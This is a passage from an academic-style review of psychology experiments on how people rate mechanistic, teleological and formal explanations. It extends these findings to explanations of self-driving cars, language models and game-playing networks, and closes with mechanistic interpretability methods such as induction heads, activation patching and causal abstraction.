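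Mechanistic and teleological explanations again scored about the same, at 6.95 and 7.17 (p = 0.10), and each scored higher when it suited the task. Formal explanations scored only about a quarter of a point higher with the grouping task, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.16). The researchers suspect that the task was too vague, since a museum can group things by theme as well as by kind. They excluded 317 people, nearly two-fifths of all participants, for failing a memory check, so the results describe fairly attentive readers.

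A task that makes causes useful also makes people think about causes, and they might rate whatever is on their minds more highly. The third experiment, with 246 people and only artefacts, was meant to separate usefulness from salience. Some participants played a guessing game. Before guessing whether a hidden refrigerator lowered its temperature, they could find out either whether it had the sensor or whether it kept food fresh longer. Feedback showed that one type of clue led to correct guesses 90–95% of the time and the other only 55–60%. Other participants played a shopping game, in which they picked the feature that was harder (or easier) to remember. Causes had odd names like "martion sensor", so choosing the harder feature drew attention to causes, and choosing the easier one to functions, without making either useful.

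After the guessing game, people rated mechanistic explanations at 7.97 if causes had been the useful clue and 6.78 if functions had. Their ratings of teleological explanations differed little (5.95 and 6.13). The shopping game made no significant difference to ratings of either kind, even though it influenced people's choices more strongly than the guessing game did. This suggests that salience alone doesn't affect ratings unless the clue is also useful. But the evidence would be stronger if the effects of the two games had differed significantly from each other, and they did not (p = 0.098).

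Mechanisms scored higher than purposes in the guessing game, even among players who had learned that functions were the better clue. So the tie in the first two experiments does not hold in every setting. Participants in the third experiment who played neither game slightly favored purposes (7.17, compared with 6.81 for mechanisms).

Chin-Parker and Bradner (2010), unlike some other researchers, found that context changed which explanations people produced but not how they rated them. Vasilyeva and colleagues point out that those participants were explaining a video clip in general terms and rated explanations only after writing their own.

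### Whether people prefer mechanisms or purposes

Joo, Yousif and Keil (2021), in *What is a 'mechanism'?*, describe two long-running, parallel lines of research. In one, people seek out and prefer mechanistic explanations, and in the other they prefer teleological ones. As part of the second, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) tested professional physical scientists under time pressure. They reported "tenacious teleological tendencies" even in this group and interpreted thinking in terms of purpose as a cognitive default. Such a default is compatible with the ratings above, because what people accept in a hurry may differ from what they judge best when they have time.

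Studies of children conflict too. In *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, Lombrozo and Carey (2006) recount how Frank Keil asked children whether plants are green because it is better for the plants and helps there be more of them, or because tiny parts in them mix to give the colour. Seven- and eight-year-olds preferred the purpose for plants but the mechanism for emeralds. Deborah Kelemen objected that people use "helps there be more" only of living things, so the wording may have given the answer away. She asked instead whether a rock is pointy because small pieces of material built up on it, or because the point stops animals from sitting there. Children chose the purpose even for rocks, whereas adults chose purposes only for artefacts and parts of living things.

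Joo and colleagues think the two lines of research may have used different sorts of mechanistic explanation. These tend to be constitutive in studies where people prefer them, and etiological in studies where people prefer explanations that cite a purpose. One constitutive explanation describes a pump pushing cooling liquid through a refrigerator's pipes. Kelemen's mechanistic explanation for an animal's long tail, by contrast, was that its feathers were big and stuck out behind its body. Joo and colleagues read this as a finished chain of events.

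Two experiments tested whether people prefer constitutive explanations, which describe how something works, to explanations of how it came to exist. In the first, a hundred people watched twelve short animations of animals, artefacts and non-living natural things, and chose which of two questions they would rather have answered. For an owl turning its head almost all the way round, they chose between how the twisting works and how the owl's neck came to exist. In the second, another hundred people chose the more informative of two explanations. For the owl, one was that the neck bones have large openings through which blood vessels can slide, and the other was an account of how the openings and vessels grew. People preferred the constitutive option in both experiments and for all three types of item.

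The owl example also shows a weakness. Participants had just watched an owl twist its neck, and only the constitutive option explained the twisting, whereas the etiological one explained how the neck came to be. People might well have chosen differently after seeing a canyon and wondering where it came from. Joo and colleagues also did not compare either kind of mechanism with a purpose in these experiments, so their account of the conflict is plausible but still needs a direct test.

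When people supply their own explanations, they mention functions more often than mechanisms. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, told 252 people about items such as the narp, a plant whose speckled pattern comes from a gene called XP2 and attracts butterflies that pollinate it. They then asked why narps have a speckled pattern, which either fact could explain. Across all the items, 193 people mentioned a function and 91 a mechanism, with some mentioning both. Lombrozo and Gwynne warn against concluding much from this, because nobody can write a mechanistic and a teleological explanation that match in every other way. People may just find butterflies more interesting than a gene with a meaningless name. The same warning applies to the tie in the ratings that Vasilyeva and colleagues collected, so the safest conclusion is that nobody has shown a general preference for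 either kind.

### When people accept a purpose as an explanation

According to Wright's account of functions, a purpose explains why something is there only if it helped to bring that thing about. Lombrozo and Carey tested whether people's judgements follow this rule. They gave 36 Harvard undergraduates short stories, including one about Sally, who owns a park where tourists picnic in caves and like the ones that echo. In one version, Sally knows this and enlarges her caves to make them echo. In another, she doesn't know about the echoes but enlarges the caves because she has noticed that large ones are popular. In the third, she enlarges them by accident while making them safer.

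Participants then judged whether "because larger caves produce audible echoes" was a true answer to the question of why Sally's caves are large. Across all the stories, 86% accepted the teleological answer when the character intended the purpose, 50% when the purpose worked only through popularity, and 17% when the change was an accident. Responses did not differ significantly between stories about artefacts, body parts and natural objects. At least 92% accepted the mechanistic answer (Sally enlarged them) in every version. How a feature came about therefore strongly affects whether people accept a teleological explanation, but has little effect on whether they accept this simple mechanistic one.

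The 50% is puzzling, because the echoes did help to bring about the larger caves in that version. Tourists liked the caves because they echoed, and Sally enlarged them because tourists liked them. To check whether half of the participants had missed this connection, Lombrozo and Carey gave 32 students similar stories with an extra question. In one, a genetic engineer gives all his weed-eating gophers pointy claws because such gophers sell well, without realising that they sell well because the claws damage weed roots. The students had to say whether he would still have done this if the claws had not damaged roots. Across the stories, they recognised in 81% of their answers that the function had made a difference, but they accepted the purpose as an explanation only 53% of the time, so some who understood the story still rejected the explanation.

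Alternatively, people might accept a purpose only if somebody had it in mind. The next experiment compared two accounts of why a species of lemur has large eyes, which help it catch insects in dim light. In one, anthropologists bred the lemurs with the largest eyes, and in the other, natural selection favoured them. If people required an intention, they should have accepted the purpose more readily for breeding. Instead, 78% accepted it for breeding and 94% for natural selection, a difference that was not significant with only 36 participants. Some people misunderstand natural selection as deliberate, but nobody in this experiment agreed that the animals had the trait because they wanted it.

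Lombrozo and Carey suspected that the cave and gopher stories lacked a familiar pattern. To test this, they had some participants read two other stories about the same engineer, who also gave his gophers large appetites and large noses because those sold well, again without knowing why. Of these participants, 81% accepted that the gophers have pointy claws because the claws damage weed roots, compared with 58% of those who read only the story about claws. Repeating stories in which the useful feature was an accident had no such effect, so mentioning functions more often wasn't enough.

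They conclude that people accept a purpose when it helped to cause the thing explained and did so by a process that follows a predictable pattern. Wright's account includes only the causal condition. The second condition was tested on small groups, mostly students at selective American universities, but two different manipulations supported it. A further experiment with 36 students also supported it. Those who accepted a purpose in one story found a similar second story more plausible, at 6.23 against 5.50 on a seven-point scale.

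### Explanation for export

Lombrozo and Carey propose the "explanation for export" hypothesis to explain why a predictable pattern matters even when the purpose made the same causal difference either way. On this hypothesis, explanations serve to pick out information that people can use to predict or change what happens in new cases. Oxygen and an unattended campfire both cause a forest fire, but people cite the campfire because oxygen is nearly always present, so it doesn't account for why a fire starts on one day and not another. Likewise, a purpose is worth citing if similar processes usually respond to purposes. Knowing that large caves echo helps people predict what an owner who wants echoes will do, but is little help with an owner who has never noticed them.

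The hypothesis explains why Vasilyeva and colleagues found higher ratings for explanations that suited the task. It also implies that the explanation a person holds affects what they infer about new cases. Lombrozo and Gwynne tested this with two more invented plants, tomas and laks. Tomas have the same XP2 gene as narps, but their speckles are for camouflage. Laks have a different gene, but their speckles attract butterflies, as in narps. Participants learned another fact about the narps' pattern, for instance that it is very dense, and rated on a nine-point scale how likely the other plants' patterns were to be dense too.

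People who had explained the speckles by their function gave ratings about 0.9 points higher for plants that shared the function. Explaining the speckles by the gene made no significant difference to ratings for plants that shared the gene. This was only a correlation, so in a second experiment Lombrozo and Gwynne assigned explanations to 484 people. Everyone read about both the gene and the butterflies, then read that narps have a speckled pattern either "because of the XP2 gene" or "to attract butterflies". Ratings for plants with the same function averaged 6.07 after the functional explanation and 5.69 after the mechanistic one. Ratings for plants with the same mechanism were about the same after either explanation, at 5.57 and 5.67 respectively.

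Since all the participants had the same facts, the explanation must have affected which facts they used. The effect is modest, and the results clearly supported only the functional half of the prediction. People who had read sample functional explanations also wrote more functional explanations of other items, whether or not they had moved from organisms to artefacts. Lombrozo and Gwynne found no sign that people who relied more on shared functions relied less on shared mechanisms, although the ratings of explanations did show a weak trade-off between the two kinds.

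A mechanism may need to be described in more detail than the name of a gene before people can use it to decide what to do. In the nineteenth century, about 10% of the women who gave birth in one clinic of the Vienna General Hospital died of puerperal fever, compared with under 4% in another. The difference was good evidence that something about the first clinic was causing deaths, but it didn't explain them. Ignaz Semmelweis worked out that doctors were carrying matter from corpses on their hands from autopsies to deliveries. The midwives in the other clinic didn't do autopsies. Knowing this mechanism, he could predict that washing hands would help and that moving the women to another room would not.

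*Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (2022) tells of this case and reports five experiments, with about 1,700 participants in all, on what people need in order to accept a cause and what they need in order to accept an explanation. In a typical item, participants read about a survey of 160 coastal residents, some of whom were raising twins and some of whom had detected an approaching tsunami early. A table showed how often the two went together. The measure of this covariation was

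ΔP = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

which is 0 when the supposed cause makes no difference and 1 when the effect occurs always with the cause and never without it. Some participants also read a possible mechanism: parents of twins get used to telling apart two very similar things, so they become good at noticing slight changes in their surroundings. Some then rated how strong the causal relationship was, and others how good it was to say that a resident detected the tsunami because of raising twins.

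Covariation and mechanism information each affected both causal and explanation ratings, but by different amounts. In the second experiment, going from no covariation to perfect covariation raised causal ratings by about 5.1 points on a nine-point scale and explanation ratings by about 3.1. Describing the mechanism raised causal ratings by 0.4 and explanation ratings by 1.0. Mechanisms also mattered more for explanations than for causal claims in two later experiments, but the first experiment had shown only an unreliable difference in that direction. Covariation affected causal claims more than explanations in every experiment that tested this, but in the last of them the difference was not significant after a correction (p = 0.094).

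In the last experiment, participants also made judgements about new people. Strong covariation made them more confident that someone else raising twins would detect a tsunami early, but it had no effect on their judgements about people such as an expert at spotting forged paintings, who might have the same eye for detail. Knowing the mechanism raised their confidence in both cases, and raised it more for the forgery expert. This fits the idea of explanation for export well, since participants could use the mechanism to recognise which unfamiliar cases were relevantly similar.

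These five experiments show that people value having a mechanism over having none, and that they value it more when judging explanations than when judging causes. They don't show that people prefer mechanisms to all other explanations, because none of them compares a mechanism with a purpose. Even the participants who rated explanations responded more to the covariation than to the mechanism, although the tables ranged from no relationship to a perfect one, which made a large effect of covariation more likely.

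### Explaining by kind

Prasada and Dillingham tested formal explanations of familiar kinds. Participants read a question, such as why a particular dog has four legs, and rated on a seven-point scale how good or natural an answer "because it's a dog" was. They rated formal explanations higher for properties with a principled connection to the kind than for properties that are merely common in it, such as a barn being red. The low scores for formal explanations of glentas and uniories therefore don't show that people always dislike formal explanations.

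Haward, Wagner and colleagues (2018), in *The development of principled connections and kind representations*, asked whether young children make the same distinction. Their first experiment tested 43 children aged four and five, 33 aged six and seven, and 36 adults. A puppet showed each child a picture of something ordinary, such as a cow with four legs or a round plate, then a picture of a cow with three legs or a square plate, and asked whether there was something wrong with the second one. Participants said yes 68% of the time when the missing property had a principled connection to the kind and 8% when it was merely common. The difference was about the same at every age.

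Another 45 adults estimated that the principled properties were more common than the others (91% against 70%), which could have explained the gap. Haward and colleagues therefore compared three properties of each sort that were almost equally common, such as flying for birds and being yellow for school buses. The gap remained, at 67% against 9%. Three items of each sort is a small set, but a difference of four percentage points in frequency could hardly account for a gap this large.

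The second experiment asked 115 children and 40 adults to produce explanations. Participants saw pictures of two objects of the same kind and heard, for example, that both watches tell time and that the wind had blown both into the sand. When asked why the watches had sand in them, nearly everyone described what had happened. When asked why they tell time, people often answered that they are watches. Both children and adults gave such answers more often for principled properties than for merely common ones. Since the children gave causal answers about the sand, they weren't explaining every property by naming the kind. The design may have encouraged formal explanations, though, because asking why two things share a property invites people to say what else they share.

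Such answers might still only stand in for, or point to, another explanation, such as a cause that the speaker can't specify. *Are formal explanations mere placeholders or pointers?* (2023) contrasts this hypothesis with the view that formal explanations explain in their own right and can also serve as placeholders. Four experiments compared formal explanations with plain tautologies and with responses that were clearly just placeholders for an explanation based on a thing's inherent features.

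Participants did not treat formal explanations as tautologies, which agrees with the gap Vasilyeva and colleagues found between ratings of formal and circular explanations. Across different subject matters, they also accepted formal explanations for a narrower range of features than placeholders such as "because of something inside it". If "because it's a dog" meant only that, both explanations should have suited the same features. The paper concludes that the results are consistent with formal explanation being a distinct mode. A reductionist could reply that "dog" points to a more specific set of hidden causes than a vague placeholder does, so it would suit fewer features on the reductionist view as well.

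### Good explanations and true ones

Vasilyeva and colleagues stipulated that "because it's a glenta" was true, so a low rating can't mean that the explanation was false. The task people expected to do changed how good they found an explanation, but in the second experiment the task had no significant effect on how probable they found it.

Satisfaction can also rise without any new evidence. In the tsunami experiments, the mechanism was only something the survey's designers had thought of before they looked at the data. Participants had no independent reason to believe that raising twins makes people more observant of the sea, and the researchers had chosen the pairing because it suggested no obvious connection. Yet in the third experiment, including the full mechanism in the explanation raised its rating by about two points out of nine. Merely stating that some unspecified pathway linked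 the pair also raised ratings in two of the three experiments that tried it.

In the stories about caves and gophers, by contrast, many participants agreed that a function had made the difference but still did not accept it as an explanation. Their answers show what they want from an explanation; they may want it to help them predict other cases. The answers cannot settle whether Wright's account of functions is correct, or what caused any real feature of a real thing. Similarly, everyone who reads a clear account of how an attention head picks out surnames might rate it highly even if it is wrong about the network. To discover the error, someone would have to change the head's activity and see what happened to the output.

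## Experiments on how people explain machines

In the glenta experiment, the researchers decided what was true and told the participants, but people who watch a real machine don't have that help. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Balint Gyevnar and colleagues studied how people explain a car's behaviour after watching it drive, and how good other people think those explanations are.

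The 54 writers, all from the United States, each watched seven of 14 short animated traffic scenes, seen from above, and learned where a blue car was heading. In one scene, the car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. The writers first described what the car did. They were then prompted to explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal (the teleological prompt), how the scene had influenced it (mechanistic), and what changes to the scene would make it act differently (counterfactual). One counterfactual answer was that without the pedestrians, the car could have sped up straight away.

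Another 382 people rated the 986 usable answers to these three prompts. Each rater read 13 explanations of one scene and scored them from 1 to 5 for how satisfying, complete and detailed they were. The researchers averaged these three scores into a measure of quality. Raters also judged how much each explanation was about the car's goals or intentions, the other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws.

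Mechanistic and teleological prompts both produced slightly better-rated explanations than counterfactual prompts did. The estimated advantage was 0.10 for mechanistic prompts (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14) and 0.09 for teleological ones (0.05 to 0.13). This near tie resembles the tie that Vasilyeva and colleagues found for invented organisms and artefacts. The type of prompt had even less effect on whether an explanation helped raters judge when to trust the car.

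The prompts didn't separate the kinds of explanation cleanly, though. Nearly three-quarters of the explanations mixed at least two kinds, and 38% of the plain descriptions contained wording about purposes, such as "waited to" or "in order to". The raters' judgements of what each explanation was about are therefore more informative than the prompts. Explanations that raters judged to be more about the car's goals got higher quality scores, whichever prompt the writer had answered. In the researchers' statistical models, this judgement was the best predictor of both quality and trust.

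Perceived purpose was not a strong predictor of how satisfying an explanation was. Its correlation with satisfaction was 0.31, compared with 0.32 for mentioning the road layout or traffic laws. Purpose was the stronger predictor only when the models accounted for the other features and for differences between raters, scenes and explanations. Writers who understood a scene well may also have both mentioned the goal and explained everything else better, in which case the goal itself would account for less of the satisfaction.

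Half of the writers read that the blue vehicle was a "self-driving car" and the other half read only "car", which the researchers took to imply a human driver. The wording made no significant difference to how good the explanations were (p = 0.44) or how much they seemed to be about purposes (p = 0.4). But the raters all read about a "self-driving car", so the experiment doesn't show whether readers value explanations about purposes equally for a human driver and a machine.

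Earlier experiments had favoured counterfactual explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues describe one by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne (2023), in which a program decided whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People were more satisfied when told that the person would have been under the limit after three units than when told that five units had put them over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people think of a car as an agent with goals, but have less reason to think of a simple rule about alcohol that way. The counterfactual prompt in Gyevnar and colleagues' own study also made purposes hard to mention. A different counterfactual, that the car would have hit the pedestrians if it had not stopped, conveys the purpose well.

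### Language models as machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues tested whether the way someone presents a language model changes what people believe about it. They made three videos, each under five minutes long and based on one of Dennett's stances. The machine video took the physical stance and described how a model generates text. The tool video took the design stance and described the tasks that models are good for. The companion video took the intentional stance and presented models as possible social partners with their own intentions. All three videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and short account of how models learn from data.

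In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of computing watched one of the videos or no video. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers sorted the capacities into three groups based on how the ratings correlated.

| Capacities | Companion video | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
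| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, and of "emotional" ones, which included having intentions and holding beliefs. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned. People who watched the video still rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale. The machine and tool videos did not noticeably change beliefs about mental capacities. Although the companion video raised capacity ratings, its viewers trusted the models' outputs less (4.31) than viewers of the tool video did (4.77).

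A follow-up in August 2025 with 604 participants found the same effect of the companion video on a shorter list of ten capacities. The participants also answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, and saw a reply to each from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were correct, and half contained a contradiction. One contradictory reply was that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but that the authorities have banned diving there. Chen and colleagues measured reliance by how often a participant gave the same answer as Theta.

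Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, and this rate did not differ significantly between video conditions (74% to 77%). They agreed with 85% of the consistent replies and 62% of the contradictory ones. The gap was larger for people who had watched the machine video (87% and 57%), so the video may have made them more alert to contradictions. But contradictory replies were correct as often as consistent ones in this experiment, so rejecting more of them would not by itself have led to more right answers.

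Using the model's replies also weakened some effects of the videos. Among people who watched the companion video, those who answered the questions before rating the capacities gave lower cognitive ratings (5.41) than those who rated the capacities first (5.83). The drop was similar for the tool video. The videos were about language models in general, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a mechanistic or teleological explanation of one particular reply.

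### Whether explanations help people predict a system

Few experiments compare how well different kinds of explanation help people with tasks such as predicting a system's next output or deciding when to rely on it. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison for mechanistic, teleological and formal explanations of a language model or classifier.

Researchers more often compare counterfactuals with feature importance, a list of how much each input counted towards an output. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants estimated the price of a house and the price an AI system would predict. They saw either no explanation, feature importance scores, or one of two sorts of counterfactual. Zohrabi and Johnson, in *Mechanistic and Counterfactual Explanations in XAI*, plan a similar comparison and will measure the gap between how well people think they understand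 a system and how well they do. Neither design includes an explanation that cites a purpose or a kind.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) does include purposes in its explanations. A BDI agent is a program written with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so an engineer can look up its goals. One explanation of why a drone flew to a charging station cites its low battery and its goal of supporting search and rescue. The questionnaire asks people which explanations they prefer and whether they feel they know how the system works. Such preferences may not carry over to other situations. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) found no overall favourite between causal and counterfactual explanations of a smart home's behaviour. People tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they could act on them.

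Formal explanations are missing from these comparisons, although people often explain language models by the kind of thing they are. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how people turn a single feature, such as training to predict the next token, into a general account of what these systems are or could become. "It does that because it's only a next-token predictor" is a formal explanation. It would be useful to know whether hearing such an explanation makes people better or worse at predicting what a model will do.

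*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) measured how well 1,150 participants could predict an image classifier's decisions after learning from examples. Some participants also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of each image that mattered to the classifier. A control group instead saw highlighting that only marked what stands out in the picture, which was not informative about the classifier. This group predicted the classifier's decisions less well than participants who saw no explanation.

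Even informative explanations don't always help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that most of the explanations added little to what people could work out for themselves when judging whether a text was positive or negative. According to the review of earlier work in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong outputs.

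*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people identify a program's goal. The researchers trained four neural networks to play Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. One network was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. The researchers treated each network's reward as its goal. A hundred participants saw moments from the games, each with an explanation, and chose which of the four goals the network had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

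| What the explanation showed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of what the network did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| The rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Its next action, described in words | 28.7% |
| The parts of the screen that most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

Only the video worked reasonably well for all four goals. The expected rewards mostly helped people recognise the network that was trying to lose a life, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. The screen highlighting, the closest of the four explanations to a mechanistic one, consistently misled people, and their most popular answer was wrong for every goal. When people read only a description of the next action, they chose survival 144 times and losing a life 86 times, although each was correct 100 times. The researchers suspect that people would rather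 believe that a player is trying to survive or eat dots than to die.

Participants' accuracy did not correlate with how easy they found the task or how well they thought they understood an explanation. When the explanation described the next action, higher confidence went with lower accuracy.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked participants to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot and showed some of them a diagram of the personality those instructions were likely to produce. To predict a trait such as empathy, the researchers compared the language model's internal activations when its instructions called for empathy with those when they called for detachment. They then measured how far the user's instructions moved the activations in the empathetic direction. The diagram increased users' trust but did not change how they revised their instructions.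 Users also misjudged 11 of 15 traits when their guesses were compared with the activation scores, but these scores are themselves only predictions of how the chatbot will behave.

### Satisfaction and faithfulness

The raters in the driving experiment liked explanations that gave the car a purpose, but they had no way to check whether the car had that purpose. The scenes were animations, and nobody was explaining a particular driving program. Suppose one program stops to avoid hitting people and another stops at every marked crossing, even an empty one. Both would stop in the scene with the pedestrians, so "it stopped to keep the pedestrians safe" would probably satisfy viewers equally well for either program. If a child ran into the road away from any crossing, only the first program would stop, so someone who had accepted the explanation could be badly wrong about what the second would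 do.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) urges the same caution about describing language models as having intentions. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what produces the system's behaviour. Researchers can measure people's satisfaction with an explanation by asking them, but have to test its faithfulness on the system itself.

As with the barometer, correct predictions don't show that a person has the right explanation. The two driving programs might behave alike for months in ordinary traffic, so a person with the wrong explanation could predict almost every stop. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, the highlighting may have correctly shown which parts of the screen influenced the network, even though people drew the wrong conclusions from it.

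The Ms. Pac-Man networks would also allow a more direct test. Researchers could tell some participants the goal that a network's training rewarded and tell others a plausible but false one, then ask everyone to rate the explanation and predict the network's next moves. If participants rated the false goals just as highly, high ratings would not be evidence that a network has the stated goal. Researchers would still be assuming that the network's goal is whatever its training rewarded, which needs separate evidence.

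## Mechanistic explanation: interventions on a network's internals

Researchers can test an explanation of a network by changing something inside the network and observing the effect on its output. Many who run such experiments call their field mechanistic interpretability, but they disagree about what "mechanistic" means.

### What counts as mechanistic

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms inside a network that explain how the network gets from its input to its output. In the broad technical sense, any description of a network's weights or activations counts as mechanistic. People also use the word for all the work of one research community, whatever its methods, and sometimes for the whole field of interpretability.

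The last two uses arose by historical accident. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image classifiers that he and other researchers at OpenAI began publishing in 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification. Members of this group later moved on to language models, where other researchers had been doing similar work since at least 2016. As a result, two papers may use the same method but only one may be called mechanistic interpretability, depending on who wrote them.

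Only the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" fits what philosophers mean by mechanistic explanation, because one can describe activations without saying what they cause. Saphra and Wiegreffe defend the focus on causes partly by citing psychological studies in which people preferred causal mechanisms to Aristotle's other kinds of explanation, but the ratings collected by Vasilyeva and colleagues don't support such a general preference. A better reason to look for mechanisms in a network is that researchers can test them with interventions that nobody could carry out on a human brain.

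Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition requires an explanation to be "model-level", "ontic", "causal-mechanistic" and "falsifiable". "Model-level" excludes, for example, an explanation that relies on the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. "Ontic" excludes the explanation that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed a pen off a desk, because the aether doesn't exist, even though the explanation describes a chain of causes.

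The term "causal-mechanistic" excludes more explanations than any other part of the definition. It rules out explaining high ice cream sales by the number of shark attacks, because the two are only correlated, and saying that the heart exists to pump blood, because this gives a purpose and leaves out the valves and muscles. It also rules out saying that a rod got longer because all metals expand when heated. This closely resembles a formal explanation, since it places the rod in a kind and cites what things of that kind do. "Because it is a language model" would be ruled out too, since both answers omit the causal steps. Such answers may still be true and useful, but under this definition they belong to another field.

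Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can match a network. A behaviourally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the network, and an explanatorily faithful one also matches its intermediate steps. Suppose one program alphabetises a list by repeatedly picking out the earliest remaining name, and another sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves. A description of the first program predicts every output of the second but is wrong about how the second works. Only an explanatorily faithful description would give a mechanistic explanation of the second program.

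### Why study how the parts work together

Much research on explaining AI uses different methods, such as feature importance scores or counterfactuals, for different audiences and questions. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, accept that these methods are useful but argue that they can't reveal how a system will behave in new circumstances. To predict that, they say, researchers need to know the system's functional organisation, meaning which parts matter, what each does and how they work together.

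Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text from the internet. Researchers found that when they stuck a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. A saliency map could have highlighted the label, but not explained why it counted for more than the fruit. Researchers looked inside the network and found neurons that respond to both images and text. From this, we can predict that other labels may mislead CLIP too. Kästner and Crook point out that a similar weakness would be dangerous in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

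They recommend borrowing the methods of biology by breaking a capacity down into simpler tasks, finding the part that carries out each task, and checking the result by putting the parts back together. Olah and colleagues did this for curve detection in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They first made images that activated particular neurons as strongly as possible, and grouped the neurons in the first five layers by what they responded to. They then traced the connections back from the neurons that responded to curves. Early neurons detect simple edge-like patterns, later neurons combine these into lines and rough curves, and still later neurons combine those into curves.

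To check that the neurons were not just detecting a few familiar curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves and found that changes of colour and fill made no difference. One of them then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the description, and its responses closely resembled those of the original. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, because the hand-made network would probably have failed if the description had been wrong.

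The curve-detection circuit involves about 50,000 parameters, yet a few sentences can describe its algorithm. But curve detection is a small part of what an image classifier does, and Kästner and Crook want explanations of whole systems, including those that people use when lives are at stake. They make a good case for seeking such explanations but don't show that researchers can find them.

### Induction heads

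An early success with transformers was the discovery of induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. Suppose a text so far reads "ABABA", where A and B stand for any two tokens. The pattern suggests that B comes next. Two attention heads in different layers can produce this prediction together:

1. In an earlier layer, one head adds information to each position about the token just before it. The second and fourth positions hold B, and they now also carry the information that the token before them was A.
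2. In a later layer, the induction head computes scores for the last position, which holds A. It gives high scores to earlier positions that carry the information "the token before this was A", so it picks out the second and fourth.
3. The induction head copies forward the token at those positions, which is B, and this raises the probability of B as the next token.

These steps work whatever A and B are, so the same pair of heads can continue a repeated surname or a repeated line of code. The explanation includes entities (the heads), activities (copying and scoring) and an organisation (the head that copies the previous token has to come first). Earlier researchers had described single attention heads with predictable behaviour, and the work on induction heads explained how two heads interact.

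Some researchers now want to reserve "mechanistic" for explanations that cover the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most early work in the field, including the work on induction heads. A complete explanation would also have to describe how the model identifies "ABABA" as a repeating two-token pattern, and how it predicts B after attending to the earlier Bs. Later layers might strengthen or cancel the induction head's contribution, so observing that the head attends to B isn't enough to show that this is why the model predicted B.

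### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects the output by copying it from one run of the network into another and letting the rest of the computation continue. For example, a researcher runs the prompt "The capital of Italy is" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs "The capital of France is", replacing the activations at one layer and one position with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Rome", the saved activations at that layer and position carried the information that changed the answer.

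Often the answer changes only partly, so researchers measure how far it moves. Let d be the logarithm of the probability of "Rome" minus that of "Paris". The effect of the patch is

effect = (d after patching − d for France) / (d for Italy − d for France)

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it has the same effect as changing the prompt. If d is −4 for France, +4 for Italy and +2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

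The researcher can repeat this at every layer and position. Suppose that only the position of the country's name matters in early layers, and only the last position matters in late layers. The information must have moved from one position to the other in the layers between. Patching the attention heads in those layers one at a time can show which of them moved it.

The choice of prompts determines the contrast class. Comparing France with Italy helps explain why the model answered "Paris" rather than "Rome". It can't show which parts of the model detect that the question is about a capital, because both prompts are about capitals. The researcher would have to compare the France prompt with one about something else, such as "The currency of France is", to find those parts.

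Ablation is a cruder intervention that removes an activation by setting it to zero or to an average value. Like silencing a neuron in the roundworm, it can miss a part's role when another part can take over. It can also disrupt more than the part's own function, because the network may never produce a value of zero there, and later layers may break down simply because the value is abnormal. Patching avoids some of this by using values from a real run, although the combination of old and new activations may still be unusual.

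### Causal abstraction

Patching can show where information is in a network without showing how the network uses it. Causal abstraction goes further by comparing the network with a simpler causal model that researchers propose as a hypothesis. If changing the network always has the same result as the corresponding change to the simpler model, the simpler model is a faithful simplification of the network.

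Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b, holds S in a particular group of units, and then adds c. Correct answers don't support this hypothesis over the alternatives, because a network that first computed b + c would give the same answers.

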